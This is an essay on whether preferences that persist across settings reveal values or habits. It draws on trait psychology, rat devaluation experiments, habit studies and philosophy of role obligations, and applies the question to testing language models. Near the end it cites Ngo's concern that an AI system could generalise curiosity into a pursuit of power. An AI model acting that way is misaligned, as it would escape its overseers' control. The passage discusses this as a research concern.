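# When preferences that persist across domains are not values, and when values do not persist

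## What the persistence test claims

The persistence test is a rule of thumb for distinguishing what someone values from what they do only out of habit. Under the test, a preference counts as a value if it persists when the situation changes, and as a habit if it disappears. People use this rule in daily life without having a name for it, and part of it closely resembles how psychologists define values.

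A woman is on time for work, for dinner at her sister's, and even on holiday, when only she knows that she planned to be at the museum at ten. Whenever her neighbour walks into his kitchen, he opens the drawer beside the stove, looks in and shuts it, but he doesn't do this in his parents' kitchen or the one at his office. Most people who knew them would say, without asking either of them, that she cares about punctuality and he has a habit.

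Both verdicts could be wrong. Perhaps the woman grew up with a father who shouted at latecomers, and now hurries out of the house whenever she sees a time written next to a plan, though she gets nothing out of being punctual and doesn't mind when other people are late. Perhaps the man keeps matches in that drawer and has a toddler at home, but there is no toddler at his office.

### The rule and its terms

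The persistence test uses a record of an agent's choices in two or more domains, in each of which the agent could have chosen otherwise. If the agent shows the same preference in every domain, the tester infers that a value lies behind the choices, and if the preference appears in only one domain, the tester infers a habit. Mistakes arise because the tester infers what produced the behaviour from a record of the behaviour alone.

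A domain, or setting, is a type of situation with its own task, place, role or audience, such as work or a family dinner. A value is a standing concern for some outcome or standard. It guides the agent's choice among different means, and the agent weighs it against other concerns, so a woman who values punctuality may still stop for a man who has fallen in the street. A habit is a response that a cue triggers because of past repetition or reward, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. A bias is a systematic tilt in choice that serves none of the agent's aims, such as a tendency to pick the first option on a list.

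The test sorts everything into values and habits, with no category for biases. A bias towards the first item in a list will appear wherever there are lists, so it passes the test. This is a false positive, meaning a habit or bias wrongly classified as a value. The punctual woman is another example, if the story about her father is true. A false negative is a value wrongly classified as a habit, as with the man and his matches. Which error is worse depends on how the tester will use the result. Parents choosing a guardian for their children should worry more about a false positive, because they would be relying on a concern that isn't there. The false negative matters more to someone who wants to make the man give up his drawer.

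### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes partly from a dispute among psychologists in the 1920s about what a trait is. Allport (1927), in *Concepts of Trait and Personality*, complained that his colleagues used the word "trait" for nearly anything; one catalogue listed tics, affability and love of fishing. Some of his colleagues held that a trait is just a socially significant habit, a response to a particular stimulus that carries over to a new one only to the extent that the two stimuli are similar. Allport instead defined a trait as a "general and habitual mode of adjustment" that directs the specific response, and he placed it above the level of specific habits.

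That definition includes the word "habitual." Allport thought of a trait as something more general that steers many habits in one direction, not as the opposite of a habit. A trait also doesn't have to be a value. Someone can be talkative in every setting without anyone considering talkativeness an ideal. Allport did propose that a person's own values form the core of personality, but he asked his colleagues only for the "tentative admission" of this. His criterion uses breadth to separate traits from habits, but it doesn't establish that a trait is a value.

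A large trial of whether honesty persists followed a year later. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes how Hartshorne and May gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently with no risk of getting caught, and quietly recorded what they did. The chance to steal money, for example, might come at a party, during play or in a classroom. If honesty were a single trait, children who stole in one place should have tended to cheat and lie in others, but they hardly did. The correlations between the measures ranged from −0.003 to 0.312, and even at the top figure one behaviour accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation.

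Allport had argued in "What Is a Trait of Personality?" (1931) that a trait is more general than a habit and that acts at odds with a trait do not prove it absent. In 1937 he made a similar argument against Hartshorne and May. Krahe illustrates his point with a child who lies to escape punishment but doesn't steal a classmate's money, having plenty of pocket money. Calling that child inconsistent assumes that lying and stealing are the same sort of act for the child, and Hartshorne and May had not checked that assumption. Allport also objected that their correlations describe a group. If two people out of four behave much the same everywhere while the other two change a great deal, the ranking of the four shifts from one situation to the next and the correlation drops, even though two of them are consistent.

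Taken too far, this reply would give every lapse a private meaning, and no behaviour could ever count against a trait. The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency*, puts the burden of proof on the person who calls someone friendly despite repeated failures to act that way. That seems right. A single late arrival shows very little, but if a woman is late for everything except work, friends who insist that she values punctuality need to explain why.

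Krahe separates several meanings of "consistency". Absolute consistency is the same behaviour regardless of the situation. The everyday persistence test demands this, though on Krahe's account even defenders of traits have rejected it as a straw man. Relative consistency is a stable ranking of people. Anna may be less bossy at a funeral than at work, but she is bossier than Ben at both. Coherence, which Krahe thinks the most promising, allows a person's behaviour to change in a predictable pattern. For example, a man might give orders only where he thinks somebody is challenging his authority. To establish this, an observer needs to know how he tends to react to such challenges, which situations he reads as challenges, and how that reading leads to the reaction. An observer who commits to all this beforehand has made a prediction that can fail, whereas working it out afterwards may only be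 making excuses for the trait.

A preference may also fail to appear in some domain because the agent had no chance to show it. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, note that a questionnaire item about going to large parties would have falsely suggested a collapse of extraversion during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also report that very few people in the Philippines agreed with an item about enjoying roller coasters, which they attribute to the rarity of roller coasters there. They recommend using many different indicators, so that the distortions specific to each tend to cancel out.

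The opposite problem arises in settings that leave an agent little choice. According to *If Gordon Allport was right* (2025), Allport held that a person's own tendencies count for more, and the situation for less, when the situation has little structure. If so, some domains give a tester better evidence than others. An office with a time clock makes almost everyone punctual, so the woman's behavior at the museum on holiday is better evidence about her than a year of mornings at work.

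The rule also comes from the definition of values. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract goals that transcend situations. The standard statement of this view comes from Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies much of the survey research on values. Schwartz's *Understanding values* (2022) lists six features that all values share. One is that they "transcend specific actions and situations", which in his view distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the examples of obedience and honesty, which may be relevant at work or in school, in sports, business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers.

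Schwartz's criterion supports the persistence test less than it seems to. If all values transcend situations, then a preference that doesn't is not a value, but one that does may still not be a value. So the criterion gives some support for calling a preference a habit when it disappears, but none for calling it a value when it persists. Even that support is partial, because the survey's word is "relevant". Honesty can be relevant at a deathbed and still be outweighed by kindness, and an observer who counts only honest remarks will record that honesty did not persist. Whether some values properly belong to a single role, such as a judge's impartiality, is a harder problem for the criterion. Schwartz's list also includes features that persistence across domains does not establish. Values refer to desirable goals, and people have feelings about them. In the survey's example, someone who values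 independence becomes aroused when it is threatened and despairs when unable to protect it.

### Ryle and Dewey on habit

The argument so far rests on the assumption that habits appear in a narrow range of settings and values in a broad one. Two philosophers give reasons to doubt that this range distinguishes habits from values at all.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), contrasted dispositions that have one kind of expression with dispositions that have indefinitely many. A smoker's habit shows in smoking, while pride shows in many different ways. Ryle's example was that Jane Austen needed a whole novel of actions, remarks and feelings to convey her heroine's particular pride. He also thought that in mere habit each performance copies the one before, whereas a person who acts intelligently uses each attempt to adjust the next.

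If Ryle is right, the persistence test counts the wrong thing. A man who bites his nails in bed, on the bus and in court repeats one response in three settings, and nobody thinks he values nail-biting. The punctual woman looks different if she also checks for closures on the railway line, rings ahead when a train is late and feels bad about keeping a friend waiting. These responses share an aim, even though they involve different behaviour. A tester who followed Ryle would look for many means to one end, and could find them all in one kitchen. If the man with the drawer has also bought a lock for it, and on some days moves the matches to a high shelf instead, that is better evidence of concern for the child than his using drawers in any number of other homes. But Ryle's contrast does not isolate values either, because vanity and irritability also show up in many ways, and few people hold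 them up as standards.

John Dewey's challenge goes deeper because he denied that habits are narrow. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described habits as demands for certain kinds of activity and wrote that "they constitute the self". He also held that habits are will, in any intelligible sense of the word. He thought a person's character results from the interpenetration of their habits, so there is no separate set of values behind the habits for a test to find. "Education as Growth", a chapter of his earlier *Democracy and Education*, conflicts with the definition of habit as a response to a cue. He wrote there that a habit "actively seeks for occasions" rather than waiting for a stimulus, and that a person feels uneasiness and intense craving when something blocks it. He had in mind the habits that make someone a physician or an engineer, which include ways of understanding a situation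 as well as ways of acting in it.

Dewey's habits pose a difficulty for the test because they have some of the marks by which Schwartz recognises a value. They are general, they direct choice, and people feel it when they can't act on them. Dewey also insisted that a habit depends on its surroundings, just as walking, in *Human Nature and Conduct*, involves the ground as well as the legs. A general habit could therefore fail to appear in a setting that doesn't support it, and the test would wrongly classify it as narrow.

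Some of this disagreement is about a word. Dewey called every acquired disposition a habit, but even if we accept his usage, we can still separate two kinds of acquired disposition by how they respond to consequences. Some change when the outcome changes in worth. The agent drops the act once its result no longer matters, finds another way when the usual one stops working, and gives way when something more important comes up. Others continue whatever the outcome is worth, as long as the cue is there. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal still works for it. This distinction holds even if Dewey is right about everything else, although it becomes a matter of degree, and a disposition can move from one end towards the other. Nor does it depend on how a disposition began. Allport likewise said that one knows a trait "not by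 its roots but by its fruits". A concern that began as a drilled response may since have become a value, and a value may have become a routine.

From here on, "habit" has the narrow sense. While the child is small, the man's checking of the drawer may well express a value. If he still checks it every evening when he knows that the child has grown up and moved out and that the matches are gone, the checking has become a habit. His behaviour in other people's kitchens would have been the same throughout.

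### Why the question arises for AI systems

People can watch their friends for decades in situations that no one arranged, but they often have to predict how a language model will behave in untried uses from a limited set of tests. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores on personality measures varied significantly more than people's, shifted more easily in response to outside inputs, and lacked the long-term stability of human personality. Someone who applied the persistence test strictly would conclude that those models had few or no standing dispositions. Allport's reply to Hartshorne and May suggests more caution. A questionnaire item may not mean the same thing to a model as to the people it was written for, so a low consistency score could reflect the questionnaire rather than the model.

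Suppose a developer has seen a model refuse, in a chat window, to help someone falsify figures. The developer now has to judge whether the model would also refuse to falsify figures while preparing a company's accounts, when it has a target to meet and no one has asked for anything improper. The natural test is to have the model prepare accounts under those conditions and see whether the refusal persists.

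## Why changing the setting exposes habits, and how much a pass proves

Whether the developer would learn anything from that test depends on how a change of setting affects a habit. The most direct evidence comes from animal experiments, in which a researcher can train a habit from scratch, check that it is a habit, and then move the animal to a different setting.

### Two things a rat can learn about a lever

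A hungry rat presses a lever in a small box and gets a food pellet. With enough repetition, the rat may come to link pressing with the box, so that the sight and smell of the box are enough to trigger pressing. Psychologists call this a stimulus-response association. The pellets strengthened the link during training, but the rat doesn't need to have a pellet in mind when it presses. The rat may also learn that pressing brings pellets, and press because it wants one. This is a response-outcome association, and behaviour that rests on it is goal-directed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* requires that goal-directed behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and that the agent want that outcome at the moment of choice.

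This difference is the best argument for the persistence test. If the box triggers the pressing, the habit should weaken when the rat is moved to another box, but what the rat knows about levers and pellets should still be useful there. Likewise, if the sight of his own drawer triggers the man's habit, he will walk past the drawers in his parents' kitchen.

A goal-directed press meets only one of the requirements for a value, which is that the response tracks its outcome. It shows that the rat wants a pellet now, but not that the rat has a standing concern it would weigh against other concerns.

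### Making the food worthless

A rat pressing a lever from habit looks the same as a rat pressing it for food pellets, as long as the pellets are good. Outcome devaluation distinguishes the two. Steinfeld (2019) used this procedure in three steps in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, a master's thesis from Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont.

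1. Train the response. A press earned a pellet only after a random interval, averaging 30 seconds, had passed. Each session ran until the rat had earned 30 pellets. Some rats had three sessions, which normally leaves pressing goal-directed, and others had twelve, which normally makes it a habit.
2. Spoil the food. With the lever out of reach, the rat got free pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After a few rounds it refused the pellets. A control group had the same injections and about as many pellets, but on different days, and went on eating.
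3. Test without food. The lever came back, but pressing it produced nothing.

No pellets arrive in the last step, because otherwise the rat could discover at the lever that pressing now brings something disgusting, and a drop in pressing might reflect only that discovery. Without pellets, the rat can hold back only by combining what it learned in training with what it has since learned about the food. The pressing is therefore goal-directed if the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, and a habit if they press just as much. Steinfeld later checked that the first group still refused the pellets and would not work for them.

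Steinfeld cites an early demonstration by Adams in 1982, in which rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as before. But Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that were still goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. They could earn pellets only while a tone was on, and they apparently stayed goal-directed because a pellet came during only half of the tones. When every tone brought one, a habit formed. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward is predictable. If he is right, a tester can't infer a habit just from how many times someone has done something.

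### Moving the rat

Thrailkill and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, combined devaluation with a change of box in four experiments, the last of which is the most informative. The boxes differed in smell, floor grid and wall pattern. Some rats received moderate training and others extensive. The researchers then gave half of each group the aversion and tested every rat both in its training box and in a second box, which it knew but had never pressed a lever in.

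All the rats pressed less in the second box. Among the moderately trained rats, those with the aversion pressed less than the controls, by the same amount in both boxes. Among the extensively trained rats, there was no difference between the two groups in either box.

Some invented figures illustrate how Thrailkill and Bouton interpret this. Suppose that in the training box the moderately trained controls press 20 times a minute and the rats with the aversion press 8 times, and that in the second box the rates are 16 and 4. The difference of 12, which is the same in both boxes, is the part of the pressing that depends on wanting the pellet. The presses that the rats with the aversion still make, for food they would refuse, are the habitual part, and these drop from 8 to 4. This subtraction assumes that the two parts simply add together. In an influential theory, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson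 proposed that they do, but the experiment did not test this.

Steinfeld then trained sixteen rats on the same response in two places, with three sessions in box A followed by twelve in box B. In B, the rats with the aversion and the controls did not reliably differ, so pressing there counted as a habit. But when the rats returned to A, the aversion made a difference again, so pressing there was still goal-directed. A second experiment with 48 rats added box C, where the animals had spent time but had not pressed before the test. Pressing was goal-directed in C too, about as strongly as in A. The long training in B had evidently not erased what the rats first learned, and they could use it without returning to A.

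The evidence that the boxes differed is weaker than this makes it sound. In the smaller experiment, a gap as large as the one in A would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if devaluation did nothing, and the gap in B about 23 times. But a clear gap in one box and an unclear one in the other do not establish that the two gaps differ, and when Steinfeld tested that directly, neither experiment gave a significant result. *Stimulus control of habits* makes a related complaint about the whole method: calling a response a habit because devaluation had no effect means treating a null result as a finding, and null results come easily with fifteen or sixteen rats. (*The evaluation of devaluation* adds that a devaluation that is too mild can make goal-directed behaviour look habitual.)

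The results are also inconsistent. In another of Steinfeld's experiments, a habit moved to a new box was goal-directed on the first day but looked like a habit again on the second, which he found hard to explain. Thrailkill and Bouton's extensively trained rats pressed less in the second box but never became goal-directed. The safest conclusion is that a new setting usually weakens a habit, but it is less certain whether a goal then takes over.

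The persistence test can mislead when a goal takes over from a habit in the new setting, because the behaviour stays the same while its cause changes. Steinfeld's rats went on pressing in box C, so someone who watched them in B and C would have called the behaviour a value, or at least a goal. That would have been right about C and wrong about B. The same might be true, though harder to see, of the punctual woman. Perhaps she leaves on time at home from routine, and on holiday because she wants to see the museum before the crowds. If so, her punctuality on holiday is good evidence of her motive there, but it doesn't show why she is punctual at home.

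### Students and cinema-goers

Researchers can't easily move people to new settings, but people sometimes move on their own. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students transferring to Texas A&M University. About a month before the semester, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, and in what circumstances. Four weeks into the semester, they reported this again, along with how strongly they now intended to do each activity. The researchers scored each habit from 0 to 9 by multiplying how often a student did the activity by how stable the circumstances had been. When they used frequency alone, most of their main findings disappeared.

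Students with strong exercise habits kept them up if they went on exercising in the same sort of place, such as a gym or at home, but not if the place changed. For students with weak habits, the place mattered little. Among students with strong habits who saw little change in their circumstances, how much they intended to exercise made hardly any difference. Among those who saw a large change, each extra point on a nine-point scale of intention went with about half a standard deviation more exercise, the steepest relation in any group. So a student who keeps exercising after her circumstances have really changed gives fairly good evidence that she means to.

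Stopping is weaker evidence, because the students' intentions also changed. On average they became keener to read a newspaper, presumably because the new university had a popular student paper, and less keen to watch television. A student who gives up television after a move may have lost a cue or changed her mind, and an observer who only counts hours can't tell which. Wood and colleagues checked for this and concluded that changed intentions could not by themselves explain the broken habits. However, the students reported all their own behaviour, and the researchers tried four measures of change for each activity. For exercise and for television, only two of the four gave the predicted pattern, and one of the television results was marginal.

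The popcorn experiments by Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, come closer to the work with rats, because the researchers varied the worth of the food as well as the setting. In a cinema, people who habitually ate popcorn there ate as much of it stale as fresh, and neither their hunger nor their liking for it made much difference. According to Lumen Learning's *Healthy Habits*, how much people ate in a meeting room depended much more on the quality of the popcorn, however strong their cinema habit was. Unlike the rats, which had no pellets during the test, the habitual eaters in the cinema could taste the bad food and kept eating it.

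The result again depends on what the tester counts. Someone who likes popcorn may well eat a fresh bag in either place, and a tester who recorded only that would report a preference that persists. But the indifference to quality disappeared in the meeting room.

In a second experiment, also in the cinema, people who ate with their non-dominant hand ate much less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. According to a University of Southern California press release, this was true even of those with strong habits. Moving people to another room is evidently only one way to interrupt a habit.

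### New settings with the old cue

A tester changes the setting to remove the cue, but the new setting may contain the same cue. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, list three things that can set off a habit: entering a place, finishing the action that usually comes before, and meeting a person who is usually there. A man who lights a cigarette after every coffee can do so in any café. Wood and colleagues had this problem when they studied breakfast habits in students who changed universities. They could not work out which features of the setting prompted breakfast until they talked to the students, who mostly went by the time of day. The study hadn't measured that cue, and moving to a new university doesn't remove it.

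The cue for a habit can be hard to identify even when the subject is a rat in a box. *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* points out that when an animal can press a lever whenever it likes, the stimuli behind the habit are usually poorly defined, and that the animal's own behaviour may prompt more of it. If each press prompts the next, the rat brings part of its cue into any box that has a lever.

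That may be one reason why the effect of a new box varies. In *A fundamental role for context in instrumental learning and extinction*, Bouton and Todd (2014) review the work on changes of context, much of it from Bouton's laboratory, where a new box reliably weakens lever pressing. Nakajima and colleagues (2000) reported a smaller effect than Bouton's laboratory did, though lever pressing did seem to weaken in a pilot experiment. Two other groups, whose animals pressed for intravenous drugs instead of food, also reported a smaller effect. The methods differed in many ways, so nobody can yet say which difference matters.

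A new setting can even bring out a habit. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats ate junk food in one box and ordinary chow in another, then learned to press levers for new foods in a third. When the experimenters tested them in the junk-food box, which had never contained a lever, their pressing was habitual. An observer who saw the response persist in a new setting might have taken it for a sign of purpose.

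Habits can also appear and disappear within one setting. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people press keys in response to targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each. The targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve, which participants learned without being told about it. Occasionally two targets appeared together, one more likely to bring a reward than the other. Within the same session, people used the practised sequence when it led to the key with the better chance of reward and held it back when it led to the other key. If everyday habits behave like this, a habit will tend to show when it agrees with a person's goals, and a tester who samples only those occasions will see it persist every time.

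Bouton also explains why habits depend on their settings in a way that puts less weight on the cue. When lever pressing is no longer rewarded, a rat stops, but it often starts again in a different box. In many such experiments, what the animal learned second depends more on the place than what it learned first does. A habit normally comes second, after a period of goal-directed pressing. If this explanation is right, the experiments apply to habits that began as goal-directed actions, and less clearly to a response that someone drilled into a child before the child had any purpose in it.

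### What a pass is worth

What the tester needs to know, then, is how often a habit survives the particular change that they make. The worth of a pass follows from that figure and from how often a value survives the same change:

odds of a value after a pass = odds before × P(persists | value) / P(persists | habit)

The odds before are the tester's odds, before seeing the new setting, that the preference is a value rather than a habit. P(persists | value) is the chance that the preference would persist if it were a value, and P(persists | habit) is the chance if it were a habit. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass favours value over habit as the explanation. Strictly, the denominator should cover everything that isn't a value, including biases.

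The numbers from here on are illustrative, because the experiments report presses per minute and slopes on a graph, not the share of habits that survive a move. Suppose the tester starts with even odds that a preference is a value or a habit, and that values persist 80% of the time and habits 20%. A value is then 4 times as likely as a habit to pass, so after a pass the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of a value is 80%. If habits persist 70% of the time instead, the ratio is about 1.14, and the same pass raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. In an office with a time clock, where nearly everybody is punctual whatever their reasons, both rates are close to 100%, so a pass is almost no evidence of a value.

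How confident a tester should be after a pass also depends on the starting odds. If the tester first thinks that only one in five such preferences is a value, the odds are 1 to 4, and a pass on even the better of these two tests raises the probability only to 50%.

The difference between 20% and 70% could come entirely from how often new settings contain the habit's cue. Suppose a habit shows up 90% of the time when its cue is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. If one new setting in eight contains the cue, habits persist in 20% of new settings, and if three in four contain it, they persist in 70%. A tester who knows the cue and has made sure it is absent can use the 10% figure, so a pass raises the probability that the preference is a value from 50% to 89%. If the cue is still present, a pass lowers that probability slightly, to 47%, because on these figures a habit then shows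 up more often than a value does.

Testing in a second new setting adds less evidence if the cue that triggers a habit could be present in both. If two passes were independent, each with a ratio of 4, the odds would be 16 to 1 and the probability of a value 94%. But suppose the cue is something the agent carries, like a wristwatch, so that it is present in both settings or in neither. If it is present one time in eight, as before, an agent acting from habit passes both tests about 11% of the time instead of 4%, and the probability of a value after two passes is only 85%. A second, similar hotel therefore adds little to the first. The tester would do better to find out whether the woman wears a watch and ask her to leave it at home.

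The same arithmetic applies to a fail. Suppose a tester starts out thinking a preference is 50% likely to be a value. If values persist in 80% of new settings and habits in 20%, a preference that disappears has a 20% chance of being a value. If values persist in only 40% of new settings and habits still persist in 20%, that chance is 43%, and the tester has learned very little from the fail.

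## Values that apply only within a role or setting

Some values disappear in almost every new setting because they only ever applied in one. For example, a judge who is strictly impartial in court gives both sides the same time to speak, ignores the fact that she went to university with one of the lawyers, and has twice ruled against a charity she admires. At home, she pays for her own daughter's piano lessons but not for those of the more gifted girl next door, and when her son falls out with a friend, she mostly believes her son. A tester who recorded her choices in both places would find that she treats people alike only in court, and would wrongly conclude that her impartiality was a habit rather than a value.

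This is a mistake, partly because the judge does nothing wrong by being partial at home. She has plenty of chances to be impartial there, but no good reason to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes common-sense morality as recognising obligations to friends, relatives and colleagues that we do not have to everyone. A mother who divided her attention equally among all the children in the street would neglect her own.

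Her conduct in court also seems aimed at fairness rather than triggered by a cue. When she noticed that she was interrupting one side more than the other, she began timing her interruptions. When her cousin's firm turned up as a party, she passed the case to a colleague. If the courtroom had simply triggered a routine, she would have heard that case like any other. She saw that she couldn't be impartial, or that nobody would believe she was, and protected the fairness of the hearing by withdrawing. Ryle would have looked for such varied means to one end, and here they all occur within a single setting.

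A more useful test would change the setting but keep the role. Suppose the judge holds a hearing by video from her kitchen, without a robe, a bench or an usher. If her impartiality is only a habit tied to the courtroom, it should weaken there.

The tester learns almost nothing by taking her out of the role altogether. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a role-bound value shows up outside its role 5% of the time and a habit shows up in a new setting 20% of the time. If the preference doesn't show up, the probability that it is a value rises from 50% to 54%. This is very weak evidence for a value, whereas the persistence test would count the same result against one.

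This defence of the judge could also be made for almost any behaviour limited to one setting. A man who bites his nails only on the bus could claim to have a value that applies only on buses. To rule that out, the tester needs a reason for drawing the boundary in one place and not another, and needs it before looking at the behaviour.

### Why a value might belong to a role

In "Role Obligations" (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and "whose content is fixed by the function of the role" (quoted by A. John Simmons). On his definition, the role also gives the requirement its force. His examples of roles include citizen, sister and bus driver.

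Courts settle disputes between people who don't trust each other, so they need a judge with no stake in the result. One purpose of a family is to give children somebody who is on their side. Anyone who understands these functions can predict that a judge should be impartial in court, in a video hearing and as an arbitrator, but needn't be at dinner with her family. Knowing what a bus is for, by contrast, wouldn't help anyone predict that a passenger bites her nails there.

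Simmons disagrees with Hardimon about where such obligations come from. Hardimon describes a "standard view" that people acquire the obligations of a job by accepting it, and that obligations nobody accepted are doubtful. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), Simmons replies that a version of this view is standard because it is true. On his account, the judge must be impartial because she accepted the post.

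Both philosophers ask what the judge must do, while the tester wants to know what she cares about. She could meet her obligation out of habit, for the salary, or because she always keeps her promises. In the last case, the value behind her conduct would be keeping promises, which she does outside her role too. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011) comes closer to the tester's question. It argues that a person who identifies with her role has a weighty reason to do its duties, since doing them gives her life meaning and is a way of determining her life for herself. But a judge who identifies with her role might care more about the robe and the deference she receives than about being fair.

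Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), bases the boundaries between settings on the goods distributed in them rather than on people's roles. He argues that different goods call for different principles of distribution because people attach different meanings to them. Public offices should go to the qualified and medical care to the sick, while love and family loyalty follow no such public rule. Injustice arises when people use their hold on one good to get another, as when a rich man buys a verdict. On this view, a judge who let family loyalty influence a verdict would misunderstand what a verdict is. Ronald Dworkin objected that people in the same society often disagree about what a good means, and medical care in the United States is an example. Judicial impartiality is an easier case for Walzer because it is less disputed, and even people who bribe judges usually hide it.

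Walzer was writing about standards for a society. John Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002) and Robert M. Adams's *A Theory of Virtue* (2006) discuss whether individuals have narrow dispositions and whether these deserve any credit. Doris thinks that experiments like Hartshorne and May's undermine belief in broad traits such as courage but leave room for local ones. Somebody might be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends, but not in many other situations. That makes narrow dispositions psychologically plausible, but it doesn't make them values, because a local trait is only reliable behaviour in a narrow kind of situation. The man who opens the drawer beside his stove has a local trait whether or not he cares about anything in the drawer.

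Adams defines virtue as persisting excellence in being for the good. He allows that it may come in modules, each tied to one area of life, which a person may or may not later join together. On this view, someone who is scrupulous about money but careless with friends' secrets still has a real excellence in their scrupulousness. Being for something, in Adams's sense, includes wanting it, respecting it and speaking up for it, as well as acting to bring it about. The judge's impartiality could therefore be a module of virtue, provided that she is for impartial justice and doesn't merely produce it.

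### The railway official who did not ask

In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) raises the most serious objection to role-bound values. He imagines J, a career railwayman who rises to schedule passenger and freight trains. Early on J is mildly curious about what the trains carry, but his superiors tell him firmly that this is not his concern, and he learns to take no notice. He still takes no notice when the freight is munitions and the passengers are Jews on their way to extermination camps. Questioned later, J says sincerely that he did not know, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he did his duty.

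Nearly everything said so far in the judge's favour is also true of J. His job had a function, and his superiors could say that a scheduler who stopped to consider every cargo would do it badly. He coped with breakdowns, so he could find new means to his end. He thought his way of life was the best and could defend it proudly. If a role's function is enough to set the limits within which a value applies, J stayed within them.

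J lacked integrity and constancy, and MacIntyre thinks no one can have the other virtues without these two. Integrity means refusing to be one kind of person in one social context and quite another elsewhere. Constancy means pursuing the same goods over long periods, whatever each new context rewards. MacIntyre contrasts these with compartmentalization, in which each sphere of life has its own norms and people switch between them, often without noticing. For example, a company's scientists may have to keep quiet while their chief executive exaggerates their progress to customers and investors, but falsifying data in a journal article would end their careers. He says that a person who lives like this has only a temporary allegiance to any standard and tends to think of virtue as being good at the current role. If the judge is such a person, her impartiality is a skill she uses in her current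 role, and she would follow different norms equally well in another job.

He also holds people responsible for ending up this way, because any job raises questions that go beyond it, such as whether to keep doing it the same way. Someone who never asks those questions must have trained herself not to think beyond the role.

MacIntyre doesn't require the judge to behave the same way everywhere. He describes an examiner who awards a prize to the candidate with the highest marks, knowing that the candidate is arrogant and that winning will make him worse. The examiner's role requires him to ignore this, and MacIntyre thinks he is right to do so. But a clerk in a lost property office who returns a gun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid can't excuse himself by citing his role. MacIntyre offers no formula for separating the two cases. He thinks that being able to tell them apart, and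 to give reasons, is part of being a moral agent.

*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) makes the difference easier to state by distinguishing three views of how a role changes what its holder ought to do. The role may add reasons, which the holder weighs against all the others. It may shield the holder with a separate moral code that blocks every outside reason. Or it may filter, so that the holder acts on a narrower range of considerations. Russell argues for filtering, which fits the examiner well, because the role excludes the candidate's arrogance without excluding everything. J's defence relies on shielding. But a value is something an agent weighs against other concerns, so it would be hard to call the judge's routine a value if nothing outside the court could ever count against it.

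Suppose parliament passes a law that takes away the homes of an unpopular minority. One judge gives each family exactly ten minutes and evicts them all, telling herself that the content of the law is not her responsibility. Another finds that she can no longer act as if fairness required only equal time. In ordinary years, a tester might never have been able to tell the two judges apart, in court or at home.

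MacIntyre has identified a real possibility, but he offers little evidence that it is common. He mentions a study of the American electric power industry in the 1970s, in which executives answered much the same questions somewhat differently as executives, as parents and as citizens, and seemed unaware of doing so. He calls this an incidental discovery and a mild example, and gives no figures. He may also draw too sharp a line between a role and the person who steps back from it. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, considers a financial adviser who can satisfy the terms of her probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. As the title indicates, a role can include an obligation to change what the role demands, so an adviser who objects may be doing her job better than one who complies.

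### A narrow value as part of a wider one

One reply to the charge that the judge is divided is that a single value lies behind both kinds of conduct. Perhaps she wants the people who depend on her to be treated well. Litigants are usually best off with a neutral judge, and children need a parent who takes their side. If so, her value persists across both roles, and we need not suppose that any values are role-bound.

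This reply is too easy if an observer can simply redescribe the preference until it persists. It is worth testing if it is about how the judge's values are organised, because then it could be false. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes the relevant process, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievement. Someone with many separate worries about harm to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the values one already has. Utilitarians strongly favour simplicity and have to accept conclusions that most people reject. People hardly systematise at all in other areas, such as food, where few feel any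 need for a general theory of what they like.

Ngo's main concern is that an AI system might systematise acceptable values into dangerous ones, for example by turning curiosity and a liking for new tools into a pursuit of power. But he also argues that once a narrow value has become a special case of a wider one, the wider value can overrule it, and this applies equally to the judge. He imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

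Suppose a tenant with a hopeless lawyer is about to lose her home on a technicality, and the judge could tilt the hearing in the tenant's favour without anyone finding out. If the judge values impartiality only as a way of treating dependent people well, she has a strong reason to tilt it. If she won't, although she thinks the tenant would be better off and the landlord would hardly notice, then she probably values impartiality in court for its own sake. The two accounts of her values predict different behaviour here, though they predict the same behaviour on an ordinary day.

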